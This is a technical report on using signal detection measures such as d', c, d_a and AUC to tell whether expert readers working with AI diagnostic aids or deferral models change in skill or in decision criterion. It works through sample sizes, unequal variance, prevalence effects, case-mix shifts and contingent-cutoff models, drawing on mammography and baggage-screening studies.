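Suppose a hospital compares two periods, each with 100 positive and 100 negative cases. If the reader has not changed, the difference between the two estimates of d' has a standard error of √2 × 0.223, or about 0.32, and the difference for c has a standard error of about 0.16. A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.62 for d' and 0.31 for c.

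If the estimates equaled the true values, the check would detect the lenient reader's 0.40 drop in criterion but not the weaker reader's 0.52 drop in d'. Because estimates scatter around the true values, the check would detect the criterion shift about 72% of the time and the loss of skill about 41% of the time.

So a check of this size is much better at detecting criterion shifts than losses of skill. A team that finds a significant change in c but not in d' can't conclude that the AI moved the threshold and left skill intact, because the interval around its estimate of the change in d' extends 0.62 in each direction, wide enough to include the weaker reader's entire loss. The team should report that interval as well as the non-significant result.

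The number of cases needed depends on prevalence. According to Medical Economics' *AI-powered mammography screening shows promise in new study*, radiologists in one screening study found 5.01 cancers per 1,000 women without AI. If they found 80% of the cancers, as the baseline reader does, about 6.3 women per 1,000 had cancer. The table gives the cases needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the changes in the running example.

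| Prevalence | Criterion shift: positive cases | Criterion shift: all cases | Loss of skill: positive cases | Loss of skill: all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (test set) | 121 | 242 | 260 | 520 |
| 5% | 63 | 1,250 | 117 | 2,350 |
| 0.63% (screening) | 60 | 9,600 | 110 | 17,600 |

At low prevalence, fewer positive cases are needed because negative ones are so plentiful that the false-alarm rate has almost no error, but the total number of cases needed is still far larger. The breast specialists in *Improving the Performance of Radiologists Using Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection Support Software* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) each read more than 3,000 mammograms a year. At 3,000 a year, detecting a loss of skill of this size in one reader would take almost six years per period, even if every missed cancer were eventually found. Ordinary screening results are therefore of little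 use for detecting such a loss in a single reader. The realistic option is to use a test set with many cancers or to analyze many readers together.

When low prevalence makes the hit rate the source of nearly all the error, the errors in d' and c are also correlated. A chance run of missed cancers that lowers z(hit rate) by 0.2 lowers d' by 0.2 and raises c by 0.1, which can make a reader appear both less skilled and stricter when neither skill nor threshold has changed.

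These numbers apply when the two periods use different cases. In a crossover study, the same case tends to be hard both times, so the error in the difference is usually smaller than the formula gives.

### When positive cases vary more than negative ones

The assumption that both distributions have the same standard deviation is often wrong, and more data will not correct the errors this causes. Cancers range from obvious masses to faint distortions, so the evidence for cancer may well vary more than the evidence for healthy tissue.

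Plotting the ROC curve with z values on both axes shows whether the positive and negative cases have equal standard deviations. If both distributions are normal, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the negative cases divided by that of the positive cases. The formula for d' assumes the two are equal, which gives a slope of 1. The slope is below 1 when the positive cases vary more.

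Consider a reader whose skill never changes and whose line is

z(hit rate) = 1.6 + 0.6 × z(false-alarm rate).

At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the hit rate is 0.80 and d' is 2.11. If the reader becomes more lenient and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.25, the hit rate rises to 0.88 and d' falls by 0.24 to 1.87, even though the reader has stayed on the same ROC curve. In a small study, random error would hide this drop. In a large study, it would appear as a statistically significant loss of skill, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this one.

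The measure d_a corrects for the slope s:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)].

The sensitivity measure d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It equals d' when s is 1. In the example, d_a is 1.94 at both points.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, observed the same pattern in professionals. They showed 31 certified airport screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item such as a gun, knife or bomb. Half of these items were familiar from training and the rest were new. The screeners decided as they would at work in two blocks, and in the other two they were told to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed their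 answers under this instruction, so the researchers analysed only the other 21.

| Items and instruction | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | d_a (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, normal | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| Familiar, lenient | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| New, normal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 1.28 |
| New, lenient | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.19 |

Asking for leniency significantly lowered d' for both sorts of item, while the changes in d_a were small enough to be due to chance. The instruction seems unlikely to have made the screeners worse. They took longer over each bag, which should have helped them if anything, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items about as often as before. The slope of 0.6 used to calculate d_a came from earlier experiments that varied how often threats appeared, so the researchers did not choose it to fit these results.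 A', a popular alternative to d' that estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point, also fell. Like d', it implies a symmetrical curve, although some researchers call it assumption-free.

In a second experiment, 122 screeners rated their confidence, and the average slope was 0.54. But Sterchi and colleagues expect the slope to approach 1 when a task is very hard, cite one study that implies a slope above 1, and warn against applying their figure to medical images. When the true slope is unknown, they advise calculating d_a twice, once with a slope of 0.5 and once with a slope of 1.

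In the running example, the weaker reader loses 0.52 in sensitivity with a slope of 1 and 0.50 with a slope of 0.5, so sensitivity falls under either assumption. The lenient reader's result depends more on the slope. The example holds that reader's d' constant, but with a slope of 0.5 the same rates imply that d_a rose from 1.88 to 2.13. If positive cases do vary more than negative ones, a reader who becomes more lenient at a constant d' has improved.

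The problem also occurs outside baggage screening. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a faint pattern or letter. The evidence varied about 1.5 times as much when the target was present. On average d' was 1.85 but d_a was only 1.43, and the overestimate was larger for people with stricter criteria. Part of the gap may arise because confidence ratings carry less information than the theory assumes. They also estimated the slope without ratings, by treating fast answers as confident ones, and got a similar average d_a of 1.36. Response times are a convenient fallback because a deferral system can log them automatically, although a radiologist's times also include interruptions and dictation.

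### Why a constant specificity does not mean a constant criterion

The criterion c can change a great deal while the false-alarm rate stays the same. Many studies of AI assistance report that readers found more cancers and that "specificity was unchanged", but this doesn't show that the AI improved skill without changing the criterion.

Lee and colleagues had ten radiologists rate 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, once with AI and once without, two months apart. The study's first two authors work for Lunit, which makes the software. According to the abstract, the five breast specialists' hit rate rose from 74.6% to 88.6% with AI, while their specificity went from 66.6% to 66.4%. Applying the formulas to these rates, d' rises from 1.09 to 1.63 and c falls from −0.12 to −0.39. This shift in c is two thirds as large as the lenient reader's.

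The aided figures in the abstract appear to be wrong, because the five specialists' results average to a hit rate of 86.6% and a specificity of 64.4%. Those averages give a d' of 1.48 and a c of −0.37, so the point still holds. The five general radiologists are a clearer example. With AI assistance, their hit rate rose from 51.2% to 79.4%, while their specificity barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.0%. Their d' rose from 0.58 to 1.35 (the aided value includes whatever the AI contributed), and their c fell from 0.26 to −0.15.

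The criterion is defined as c = k − d'/2, where k is the cutoff measured from the mean of the negative cases. (*The complete design in the composite face paradigm*, a work on face perception, uses this version of the formula.) The false-alarm rate depends only on k, so if d' rises while k stays fixed, the false-alarm rate doesn't change but c falls by half the increase in d'.

Whether the general radiologists became more lenient depends on the measure. They were about as lenient as before in how suspicious a healthy mammogram had to look for them to say yes, since their false-alarm rate stayed near 30%. But c fell from 0.26, which indicates more leniency. If they had kept c at 0.26 with a d' of 1.35, their hit rate would have been 66% and their false-alarm rate 18%. Instead, they used the entire gain in d' to find more cancers. A report should make clear which measure of leniency it means.

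A third measure, β, is the height of the positive distribution at the cutoff divided by the height of the negative one. A β of 2 means that the expert says yes only when the evidence is at least twice as likely to come from a positive case. With equal spreads, β is e raised to the power c × d'. The measures agree about the lenient reader but not about the weaker one:

| Reader | c | k | β |
|---|---|---|---|
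| Baseline | 0.22 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Lenient | −0.18 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Weaker | 0.22 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

If the criterion is measured by k, the weaker reader has lost skill and also become more lenient. The running example is a "pure" loss of skill only because the criterion here is defined as c.

If an expert weighs the costs of errors against the prevalence, the best cutoff corresponds to a fixed β, so a change in β suggests that the expert's view of costs or prevalence has changed. Estimating k requires only negative cases, so at screening prevalence a hospital can estimate it very precisely within months, but k alone cannot distinguish a lenient reader from a weaker one. This report uses c because its error is simple to calculate and because it treats false positives and false negatives alike. Analysts should choose a measure before they see the data and publish both rates, so that anyone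 can calculate the other measures.

An average can also stay the same because opposite changes cancel out. With AI, the specialists' specificity rose from 67.8% to 74.4% in women with less dense breasts and fell from 65.9% to 58.8% in women with denser ones. A rejector that treats these groups differently would need separate rates for each. One specialist's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 40%, while another's fell from 42% to 34%.

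### Confidence ratings and the area under the curve

Estimating the slope requires several points on the ROC curve, which ratings provide. The radiologists in Lee and colleagues' study rated each mammogram from 1 (definitely normal) to 7 (highly suggestive of cancer), and a rating of 3 or more counted as a yes. An analyst can instead count only a 7 as a yes, then a 6 or 7, and so on. Each cutoff gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, so seven categories give six pairs.

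On z axes, the slope of a line through these points gives s, and s and the line's intercept together give d_a. Ordinary regression is unsuitable because both rates contain error, so Sterchi and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood program. Ratings also reduce the problem of rates of 0 and 1. Hautus suggests merging neighbouring categories until no such rate remains, which avoids the need for an arbitrary constant.

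Medical studies more often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. If both distributions are normal, the AUC is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of d_a/√2. The AUC is 0.93 for both the baseline and lenient readers and 0.87 for the weaker reader.

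With AI, the general radiologists' AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.833, which corresponds to a rise in d_a from 0.68 to 1.37. These values are close to the d' values from their yes-or-no answers, so the gain does not depend on where the radiologists put the cutoff between 2 and 3. But the AUC ignores the cutoff, so a study that reports only the AUC cannot show whether the criterion moved.

Joining the points with straight lines also gives an estimate of the area, without assuming normal distributions, but the estimate is too low when there are few points. Kornbrot, in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach*, compared several ways of analysing ratings and found area-based measures of both sensitivity and bias the most consistent.

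All these methods assume that an expert's rating shows what they would decide with a different cutoff. This assumption is less certain when an AI score is on the screen, because experts may copy the score into their rating without letting it affect their decision.

### Several readers and the same cases

Adding up several readers' counts to calculate a single d' is the simplest approach, but it gives the wrong answer if the readers' criteria differ. For example, two readers might both have a d' of 2.12, one with a strict criterion (c = 0.6) and the other with a lenient one (c = −0.6). Their average hit and false-alarm rates are 0.81 and 0.19, which give a d' of only 1.79. If an AI then brings both readers to a neutral criterion, the pooled d' rises to 2.12 even though neither reader tells the cases apart any better. An AI that shows everyone the same score could easily have this effect.

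Calculating d' for each reader and averaging the results avoids this, but each estimate then rests on fewer cases and needs more corrections. The two methods also give different values. For familiar items under the normal instruction, the baggage screeners' individual d' values averaged 2.25, but their average rates give 2.15. Many published studies report only average rates. For these, Botella and Suero (2019) devised a way to estimate the variance of d' from the means and variances of the hit and false-alarm rates, allowing for readers who differ in skill, criterion or both. The method has some bias but worked well in simulated meta-analyses.

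Five specialists who read the same 100 cancers produce 500 answers, but the answers are not independent, because a cancer that one reader misses is likely to be hard for the others. Lee and colleagues give the specialists' unaided hit rate of 74.6% a 95% interval from 70.8% to 78.4%, which is what 500 independent answers would produce. If all five readers always agreed, there would be only 100 independent answers and the interval would be more than twice as wide. The correct width is between these two. For the AUC, the study used methods that allow for variation among both readers and cases. Adding readers cannot make up for having too few cases, because it reduces the error due to differences between readers but not the error due to the particular cancers in the set.

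A hierarchical model handles both problems at once. It starts from the same theory, written for a single answer:

z(probability of yes) = d' × t − c,

where t is ½ for a positive case and −½ for a negative one. Putting in the two values of t gives back z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate). The analyst then adds a change in d' and a change in c for the period after deployment or for the presence of the AI. Each reader gets an individual d', c and pair of changes, which the model assumes to come from a distribution across readers, and each case gets its own difficulty.

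Fitting all the readers' data together pulls each reader's estimates towards the group average, most strongly for readers with little data. Someone who raised no false alarms in 20 cases gets a plausible d' without any added constant, because the other readers' data indicate which values are realistic. The output includes the average change in skill and in criterion, estimates for each reader, and an error for every estimate. A deferral model that routes cases to particular people needs the individual estimates, and each reader's own record is probably too small to provide them alone.

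However, the pull towards the average makes it harder to detect a loss of skill when monitoring individual readers. If one radiologist out of twenty has lost skill and has read few cases, the model will attribute much of the drop to chance and underestimate the loss. Five readers, the number in each of Lee and colleagues' groups, are also too few to estimate well how much readers differ, so the strength of the pull depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

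## Ruling out a change in the cases the expert sees

A clear change in d' or c after deployment may come from a change in the cases rather than in the expert. A deferral model decides which cases reach the expert, so the expert sees a different mix after deployment than before. If the model answers most of the healthy cases itself, prevalence rises among the rest, and experts tend to move their criterion when prevalence changes. If it answers the easy cases itself, the expert's cases are harder on average, and the measured d' falls even if the expert judges each kind of case as well as before.

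### The best criterion at a given prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, and suppose for now that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The expert then makes the fewest errors by saying yes whenever a case with the evidence at hand is more likely to be positive than negative. This is so when p times the height of the positive distribution exceeds (1 − p) times the height of the negative one. The best cutoff is therefore the point where the ratio of the two heights, β, equals (1 − p)/p. Since β is e raised to the power c × d', taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

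c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'.

At 50% prevalence the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion is neutral. At 5% it is ln(19) = 2.94, and dividing by the baseline reader's d' of 2.12 gives a c* of 1.39. A reader with this criterion would find only 37% of the cancers and raise false alarms on 0.7% of healthy cases. This reader would be right 96% of the time, against 90% for the baseline reader, but no hospital would want this reader's criterion, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, the best β is (1 − p)/p divided by m. The baseline reader's c of 0.22 is best at 5% prevalence if a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

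The costs affect where the best criterion lies, but for a given d' they don't affect how far it moves when prevalence changes, because m drops out of the difference. Suppose a deferral model answers 800 of every 1,000 cases, all healthy, and passes the other 200, including all 50 positive ones, to the expert. Prevalence among the expert's cases rises from 5% to 25%, and the best criterion falls by 0.87, more than twice the lenient reader's shift. An expert who lowered their criterion that far would be responding sensibly to the new cases, but a before-and-after comparison would suggest that working with AI had made the expert lenient.

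Milder sorting shifts the best criterion less. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which the AI identified about four in ten cases as not needing a second look. If all of these were healthy, the best criterion for the remaining cases would be about 0.24 lower for a reader with a d' of 2.12.

### How people respond to prevalence

The formula gives the best response, but people may not follow it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as tumours, weapons or letters. Each comparison was between a low prevalence (1% to 30%, mostly 2% to 5%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). Differences were measured with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation,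 with a correction for small samples.

For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The sign is negative because the calculation subtracts the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so people were much stricter when targets were rare. g is in standard deviations, so this doesn't mean that c rose by 1.80. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which is compatible with no change. But that interval is for the average across studies. The result of a new study should fall between −0.66 and 0.92, so in any one workplace a change in prevalence might still come with a noticeable change in d'.

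The smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think that differences in study design are a more likely reason. They had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The true average shift may well be smaller than 1.80, but its direction is hardly in doubt, because even the prediction range for a new study (−3.50 to −0.10) is below zero.

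Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices, with no reliable difference between the groups, so a hospital can't assume that experience protects its readers. Feedback did seem to matter. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. At low prevalence, nearly all of this feedback confirms a correct "no", which may teach people to expect another. The evidence for the effect of feedback is weaker than for the main result, because the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86 and the team ran 24 such tests, about one of which would come out significant by chance. But the team had set out to test the effect of feedback, and experiments that varied it directly had similar results. In one that the team cites, experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells, and both groups became stricter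 at low prevalence only if they got feedback.

Radiologists seldom learn at once whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback probably overstate the criterion shift in a clinic. Without feedback, the criterion can move the opposite way. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which, as examples of a category became rarer, people began to include things they had earlier left out. Under the formula, people should answer "smooth" more readily when most galaxies are smooth, but the galaxy sorters in Pesenti and colleagues' study also did the opposite. An analyst therefore can't calculate the effect of prevalence from the formula and subtract it from the measured change in c.

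In the records, an effect of training can look like an effect of the AI. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that an initial burst of high-prevalence practice with full feedback seemed to help people who then searched for rare targets without feedback. If a hospital introduces an AI with a training session in which readers see many cancers and are told the answers, the session may make them more lenient for some time afterwards.

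### Ordinary screening, a cancer-rich list and an AI

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a Karolinska Institute study in which both prevalence and AI support changed. The study used mammograms from 379 women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. Radiologists had originally read these images during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Three other radiologists then read them as a single list with 50% prevalence, first without AI and, after a six-week break, with it. Each time, two of them read each examination and discussed it if either had flagged it, following Swedish screening practice.

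The abstract gives the specificity of the original screening as 98% (323/379), but 323/379 is 85%. The results table gives 373/379, which is 98%. That figure also fits the other counts, because the original radiologists recalled 238 of these women, of whom 232 had cancer, leaving 6 false alarms.

| Reading | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
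| Ordinary screening | 232 | 6 | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| 50% prevalence, no AI | 307 | 124 | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| 50% prevalence, with AI | 284 | 53 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

With the misprinted count of 323 correct rejections, ordinary screening would have a d' of 1.33, the same as the cancer-rich reading without AI, and the difference between them would look like a pure criterion shift. With the correct count, the criterion drops by 1.15 and d' also drops, by 1.10.

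Nobody told the radiologists how many women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common it was and became readier to recall. Prevalence is unlikely to explain the lower d', but several other factors might. The readers were different people from the original radiologists and, unlike them, had no earlier images, biopsy history or notes on symptoms. The original readings also have an advantage in the comparison because they helped determine which women were diagnosed within two years. Part of the drop may also come from assuming equal variance. If positive cases have twice the standard deviation of negative ones (a slope of 0.5), the difference in d_a is only 0.33. Some of these factors could also have lowered the criterion, so prevalence may not explain all of that drop.

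The second and third rows make a cleaner comparison because the radiologists, images and prevalence were the same. With AI, d' rose by 0.43 (or d_a by 0.14, with a slope of 0.5) and c rose by 0.42. The study's developers had set the AI's threshold to match radiologists in ordinary screening. On its own, the AI flagged 261 of the cancers and 15 healthy women, which gives it a c of 0.63. The radiologists moved towards that stricter criterion.

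If a hospital introduced AI support and a cancer-rich list at the same time, and had only the first and third rows, it would see c fall by 0.73 and d' fall by 0.68. It might conclude that the AI had made its radiologists more lenient and less skilled. In this study the AI made them stricter and improved their aided performance, so both conclusions would be backwards.

### An aid that helps at one prevalence and harms at another

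Prevalence can also determine whether an aid is useful. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example* registers an experiment in a series with a simulated AI. Participants judged whether arrays of coloured shapes were "bad" from their predominant colour. In the second-reader condition, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. The AI had a d' of 2.2 and a fairly strict criterion (c) of 0.5.

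In two earlier experiments of the series, people did better with this second reader than without it when 50% of the arrays were bad, and significantly worse when 10% were. The registered follow-up experiment tests 12 people at prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%, with feedback throughout. Results from such small groups judging coloured shapes are weak evidence of how large the effect is among radiologists, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any second reader.

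An AI with these settings has a hit rate of 0.73 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Suppose it checks the baseline reader, and their errors are independent. When the reader says no and the AI says yes, the AI is right about 75% of the time at 50% prevalence but only about 25% of the time at 10%, where healthy cases are so common that most of these objections are false alarms. When the reader says yes and the AI says no, the AI is right about 30% of the time at 50% prevalence and 80% at 10%. A reader who has learned at 50% prevalence to accept the AI's objections to a no and ignore its objections to a yes would make the wrong choice in both situations at 10%.

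AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes an experiment in which students often missed targets that detection software had failed to mark, especially when only 10% of the images contained a target. The researchers suggest that people who expect the software to mark targets apply a stricter criterion to anything unmarked.

Aided hit and false-alarm rates are therefore specific to the prevalence at which they were measured. If a deferral model changes the prevalence among the cases the expert sees, aided d' can change even if neither the expert's own skill nor the AI has changed.

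### How harder cases imitate a loss of skill

A change in case difficulty can alter d' even if the expert judges each case the same way as before. Suppose a radiologist reads easy and hard cases, with the rates in the first two rows of this table. Before deployment, three quarters of the cases are easy. The deferral model then takes over most of the easy ones, so three quarters of the cases that reach the radiologist are hard.

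| Cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.84 | 0.075 | 2.43 | 0.22 |
| Hard | 0.68 | 0.175 | 1.40 | 0.23 |
| Before: 75% easy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After: 25% easy | 0.72 | 0.15 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

The pooled hit rate after deployment is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.72, and the same weighting gives a false-alarm rate of 0.15. These are the weaker reader's rates in the running example, and the rates before deployment are the baseline reader's. The weaker reader could therefore be the baseline reader with a harder list of cases, and no amount of data on the pooled rates could distinguish these two explanations.

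The list may also become harder only among the negatives, because an AI that settles clearly normal examinations removes easy negative cases but no positive ones. If the share of easy cases among the negatives falls from 75% to 25%, the hit rate stays at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate rises to 0.15. Then d' falls to 1.88 and c to 0.10, so the radiologist appears to have become less skilled and more lenient, again without judging any case differently. This sorting also raises prevalence, which could move the criterion further, and that shift would be a real change in behaviour.

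### Testing on a fixed set of cases

The most direct remedy is to give the expert the same test cases before and after deployment, so that changes in difficulty or prevalence can't cause a difference in the results. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* describes such a tool for trauma triage, in which physicians decide whether to transfer injured patients in a simulation. Its developers use signal detection theory to separate the physicians' skill from their general inclination to transfer.

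A fixed test set measures changes in skill better than changes in criterion. Because the set has a high proportion of cancers, a reader's c on it may differ from their c at work, though two sittings under the same instructions are comparable. Even then, a reader whose worklist has become richer in cancers may carry habits from it into the test for a while. A lower c in the second sitting shows that the reader has become more lenient, but the cause could be either the AI's advice or the new worklist.

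Hiding test cases in the daily work avoids an artificial test session, but it changes the prevalence, which the test is supposed to hold constant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports laboratory experiments that added extra positive cases to a simulated screening task. In the second experiment, people found more targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and they didn't get better at telling targets from non-targets. The effect could be large in a clinic too. If a radiologist who reads 3,000 screening mammograms a year also got the 110 or so cancers needed to detect the weaker reader's loss of skill, prevalence would rise to about 4% and the best criterion would fall by 0.9. The test therefore needs either a small number of hidden cases per reader, with results pooled across many readers, or a separate session.

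### Comparing like with like in routine data

If a fixed test isn't practical, the analyst can group routine cases by difficulty and calculate d' and c within each group. For a study of cancerous white blood cells, or blasts, Trueblood (2022) had three specialists classify each image and rate its difficulty, which gave easy and hard groups of both blasts and non-blasts. It matters to rate positive and negative cases separately because sorting cases before the expert sees them can make one kind harder without the other.

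The difficulty ratings must not depend on the expert answers being studied. An analyst who calls a case hard because the expert got it wrong will find that the expert does badly on hard cases in every period. Scores from the classifier are cheaper than a panel and exist for every case, but they reflect which cases are hard for the classifier, and other cases may be hard for a person. The scores should also come from one frozen version of the classifier, since an update could move cases from one difficulty level to another.

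Sorting cases into two or three difficulty levels rarely removes the whole problem. Within the hard level, a deferral model may still send the expert the hardest cases, and d' there will then fall a little because the cases are harder. Finer levels reduce this error but leave fewer cases in each. The hierarchical model described earlier, which gives every case its own difficulty, can use all the data at once. However, it can distinguish harder cases from a decline in the reader's skill only if some of the same cases, or the same readers' answers to comparable cases, appear in both periods.

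To combine the levels into overall rates, the analyst calculates the rates within each level after deployment and weights them by the levels' proportions before deployment. In the example above, returning the easy cases to a weight of 75% restores the rates of 0.80 and 0.10 and the d' of 2.12, so the apparent loss of skill disappears. A real loss would remain. This reweighting requires the expert to have seen some cases at every level in both periods. If the deferral model handles all of the easiest cases, there are no expert answers at that level to reweight, which is another reason to send the expert a small random share of all cases.

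Weighting the cases can correct for a different case mix, but not for how readers respond to that mix. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* applied hit and false-alarm rates from a cancer-rich test set to a population with 0.6% prevalence. This gave 168 recalls per 1,000 women when a radiologist read first and 208 when the AI did. In the German screening programme, radiologists recalled about 38 per 1,000. The readers and countries differ, but much of the gap is probably because the calculation assumes readers would keep the same criterion when almost none of the women have cancer.

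For this reason, an analyst shouldn't calculate the expert's criterion, c, at one prevalence from its value at another. The analyst has to measure it from answers given at the prevalence the deferral model will produce. Changing the model's settings changes that prevalence, so the analyst may need to repeat the measurement after each adjustment.

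## Separating the aid's information from the expert's own skill

Even when the cases and their prevalence stay the same, aided answers combine what the expert sees in the image with what the aid reports, so they don't measure the expert's skill alone. For example, an aid with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 has a d' of 2.07. An expert with no skill who copied all its verdicts would have the same aided d'.

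In the Karolinska study described above, the radiologists' d' rose from 1.33 to 1.75 with AI, but by the same formulas the AI alone had a d' of about 2.25. The radiologists could have gained that much by adopting some of the AI's verdicts, without reading mammograms any better themselves. An analyst needs either unaided answers or a model of how people combine an aid's verdict with their own evidence to find out whether the radiologists' own skill changed.

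### The contingent cutoff model

Robinson and Sorkin proposed such a model in 1985 for aids that answer only yes or no. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it as the most common account of how people use these aids.

In this model, the aid first sorts the cases into two groups. Positive cases are common in the group it labels positive and rare in the group it labels negative. The expert then judges every case with the same skill as before, but applies a lenient cutoff to the first group and a strict one to the second. This is called a contingent cutoff.

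Let A be the aid's hit rate and B its false-alarm rate. A positive case lands in the "yes" pile with probability A and in the "no" pile with probability 1 − A, so the hit rate of expert and aid together is

team hit rate = A × (expert's hit rate in the "yes" pile) + (1 − A) × (expert's hit rate in the "no" pile).

Negative cases land in the "yes" pile with probability B, so

team false-alarm rate = B × (expert's false-alarm rate in the "yes" pile) + (1 − B) × (expert's false-alarm rate in the "no" pile).

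The team's d' is z(team hit rate) − z(team false-alarm rate), as for a single expert.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology article, calculates the best cutoff in each pile with the prevalence formula from the previous section: c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d', where p is now the share of positive cases in that pile. The formula assumes that both kinds of error count equally.

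Prevalence and costs affect where the two cutoffs lie but not the distance between them. Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the best difference in ln β between the piles depends only on the aid. In units of c, the distance is

ln[A(1 − B) / (B(1 − A))] / d'.

An analyst doesn't need to know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm to judge whether an expert gives an aid enough weight.

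### A reader whose skill never changes

Suppose half the cases are positive and a reader working without an aid has a d' of 1.5 and a neutral criterion. The reader then gets the aid with rates of 0.85 and 0.15, and the aid's errors are independent of the reader's.

At this prevalence, 85% of the cases in the "yes" pile are positive, so the best cutoff for that pile is ln(0.15/0.85) / 1.5 = −1.16. In the "no" pile, 15% are positive, and the best cutoff is +1.16. With these cutoffs, the reader has a hit rate of 0.97 in the "yes" pile and 0.34 in the "no" pile. The team's hit rate is 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.34 = 0.88. By the same steps, its false-alarm rate is 0.12, so its d' is 2.32.

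The table shows what happens if the reader makes a smaller or larger shift.

| Cutoffs after "yes" and "no" | Team hit rate | Team false-alarm rate | Team d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (the reader ignores the aid) | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| −0.58 and +0.58 (half the best shift) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.13 |
| −1.16 and +1.16 (the best shift) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| −2.31 and +2.31 (twice the best shift) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

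In every row the reader's own d' is 1.5 and the average of the two cutoffs is zero. A hospital that compared the reader's unaided answers before deployment with aided answers afterward would see d' rise from 1.50 to as much as 2.32 and might conclude that the AI had improved its staff's skill. If the AI went down, the reader's d' would return to 1.50.

A fall in aided d' is just as ambiguous. Suppose a faulty software update leaves the aid with rates of 0.60 and 0.40, but the reader doesn't notice and keeps the cutoffs of −1.16 and +1.16. The team's d' drops to 1.17, which is worse than the reader would do alone. The best response to such a weak aid is to shift the cutoff by only 0.27 in each direction, which would give a team d' of 1.55.

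Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest d' that a reader and an aid can reach together, for many combinations of the two. If both have a d' of 1, the team can reach about 1.3. If the reader has 1 and the aid 2, the team can reach only about 2.06, so the reader adds almost nothing to the aid. The gain is greatest when the two are about equally good. When one is much better than the other, even a moderate error in how the reader weights the aid can make the team perform worse than its better member.

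### Recovering the reader's skill from aided answers

An analyst can separate the aid's information from the expert's own skill by grouping the aided answers by the aid's verdict and calculating d' and c for each group, as in the experiment with planted errors. In the example with the best cutoffs, the reader's hit and false-alarm rates are 0.97 and 0.66 in the "yes" group and 0.34 and 0.03 in the "no" group. Both groups give a d' of 1.5, which is the reader's own d', while c is −1.16 in the "yes" group and +1.16 in the "no" group.

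This works only if the reader's errors are independent of the aid's. Meyer and Kuchar note that people and aids often receive correlated information, which also reduces how much a team can gain. Suppose half the cases are easy for both reader and aid and half are hard for both. The reader is right on 89% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, and the aid on 95% and 75%, so their overall rates are unchanged. Even if the reader ignores the aid completely, sorting by the aid's verdict gives a d' of only 1.30 in each pile, with a c of −0.15 in the "yes" pile and +0.15 in the "no" pile. The reader appears to have lost skill and to follow the aid a little, although neither is true. This happens because most of the aid's wrong verdicts are on hard cases, where the reader also makes more errors.

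If the software stores the AI's verdict even when nobody sees it, the analyst can correct for shared difficulty by sorting the unaided answers by the hidden verdict in the same way. Any difference in c between those groups comes from shared difficulty, so only the additional difference in the aided answers is an effect of seeing the verdict.

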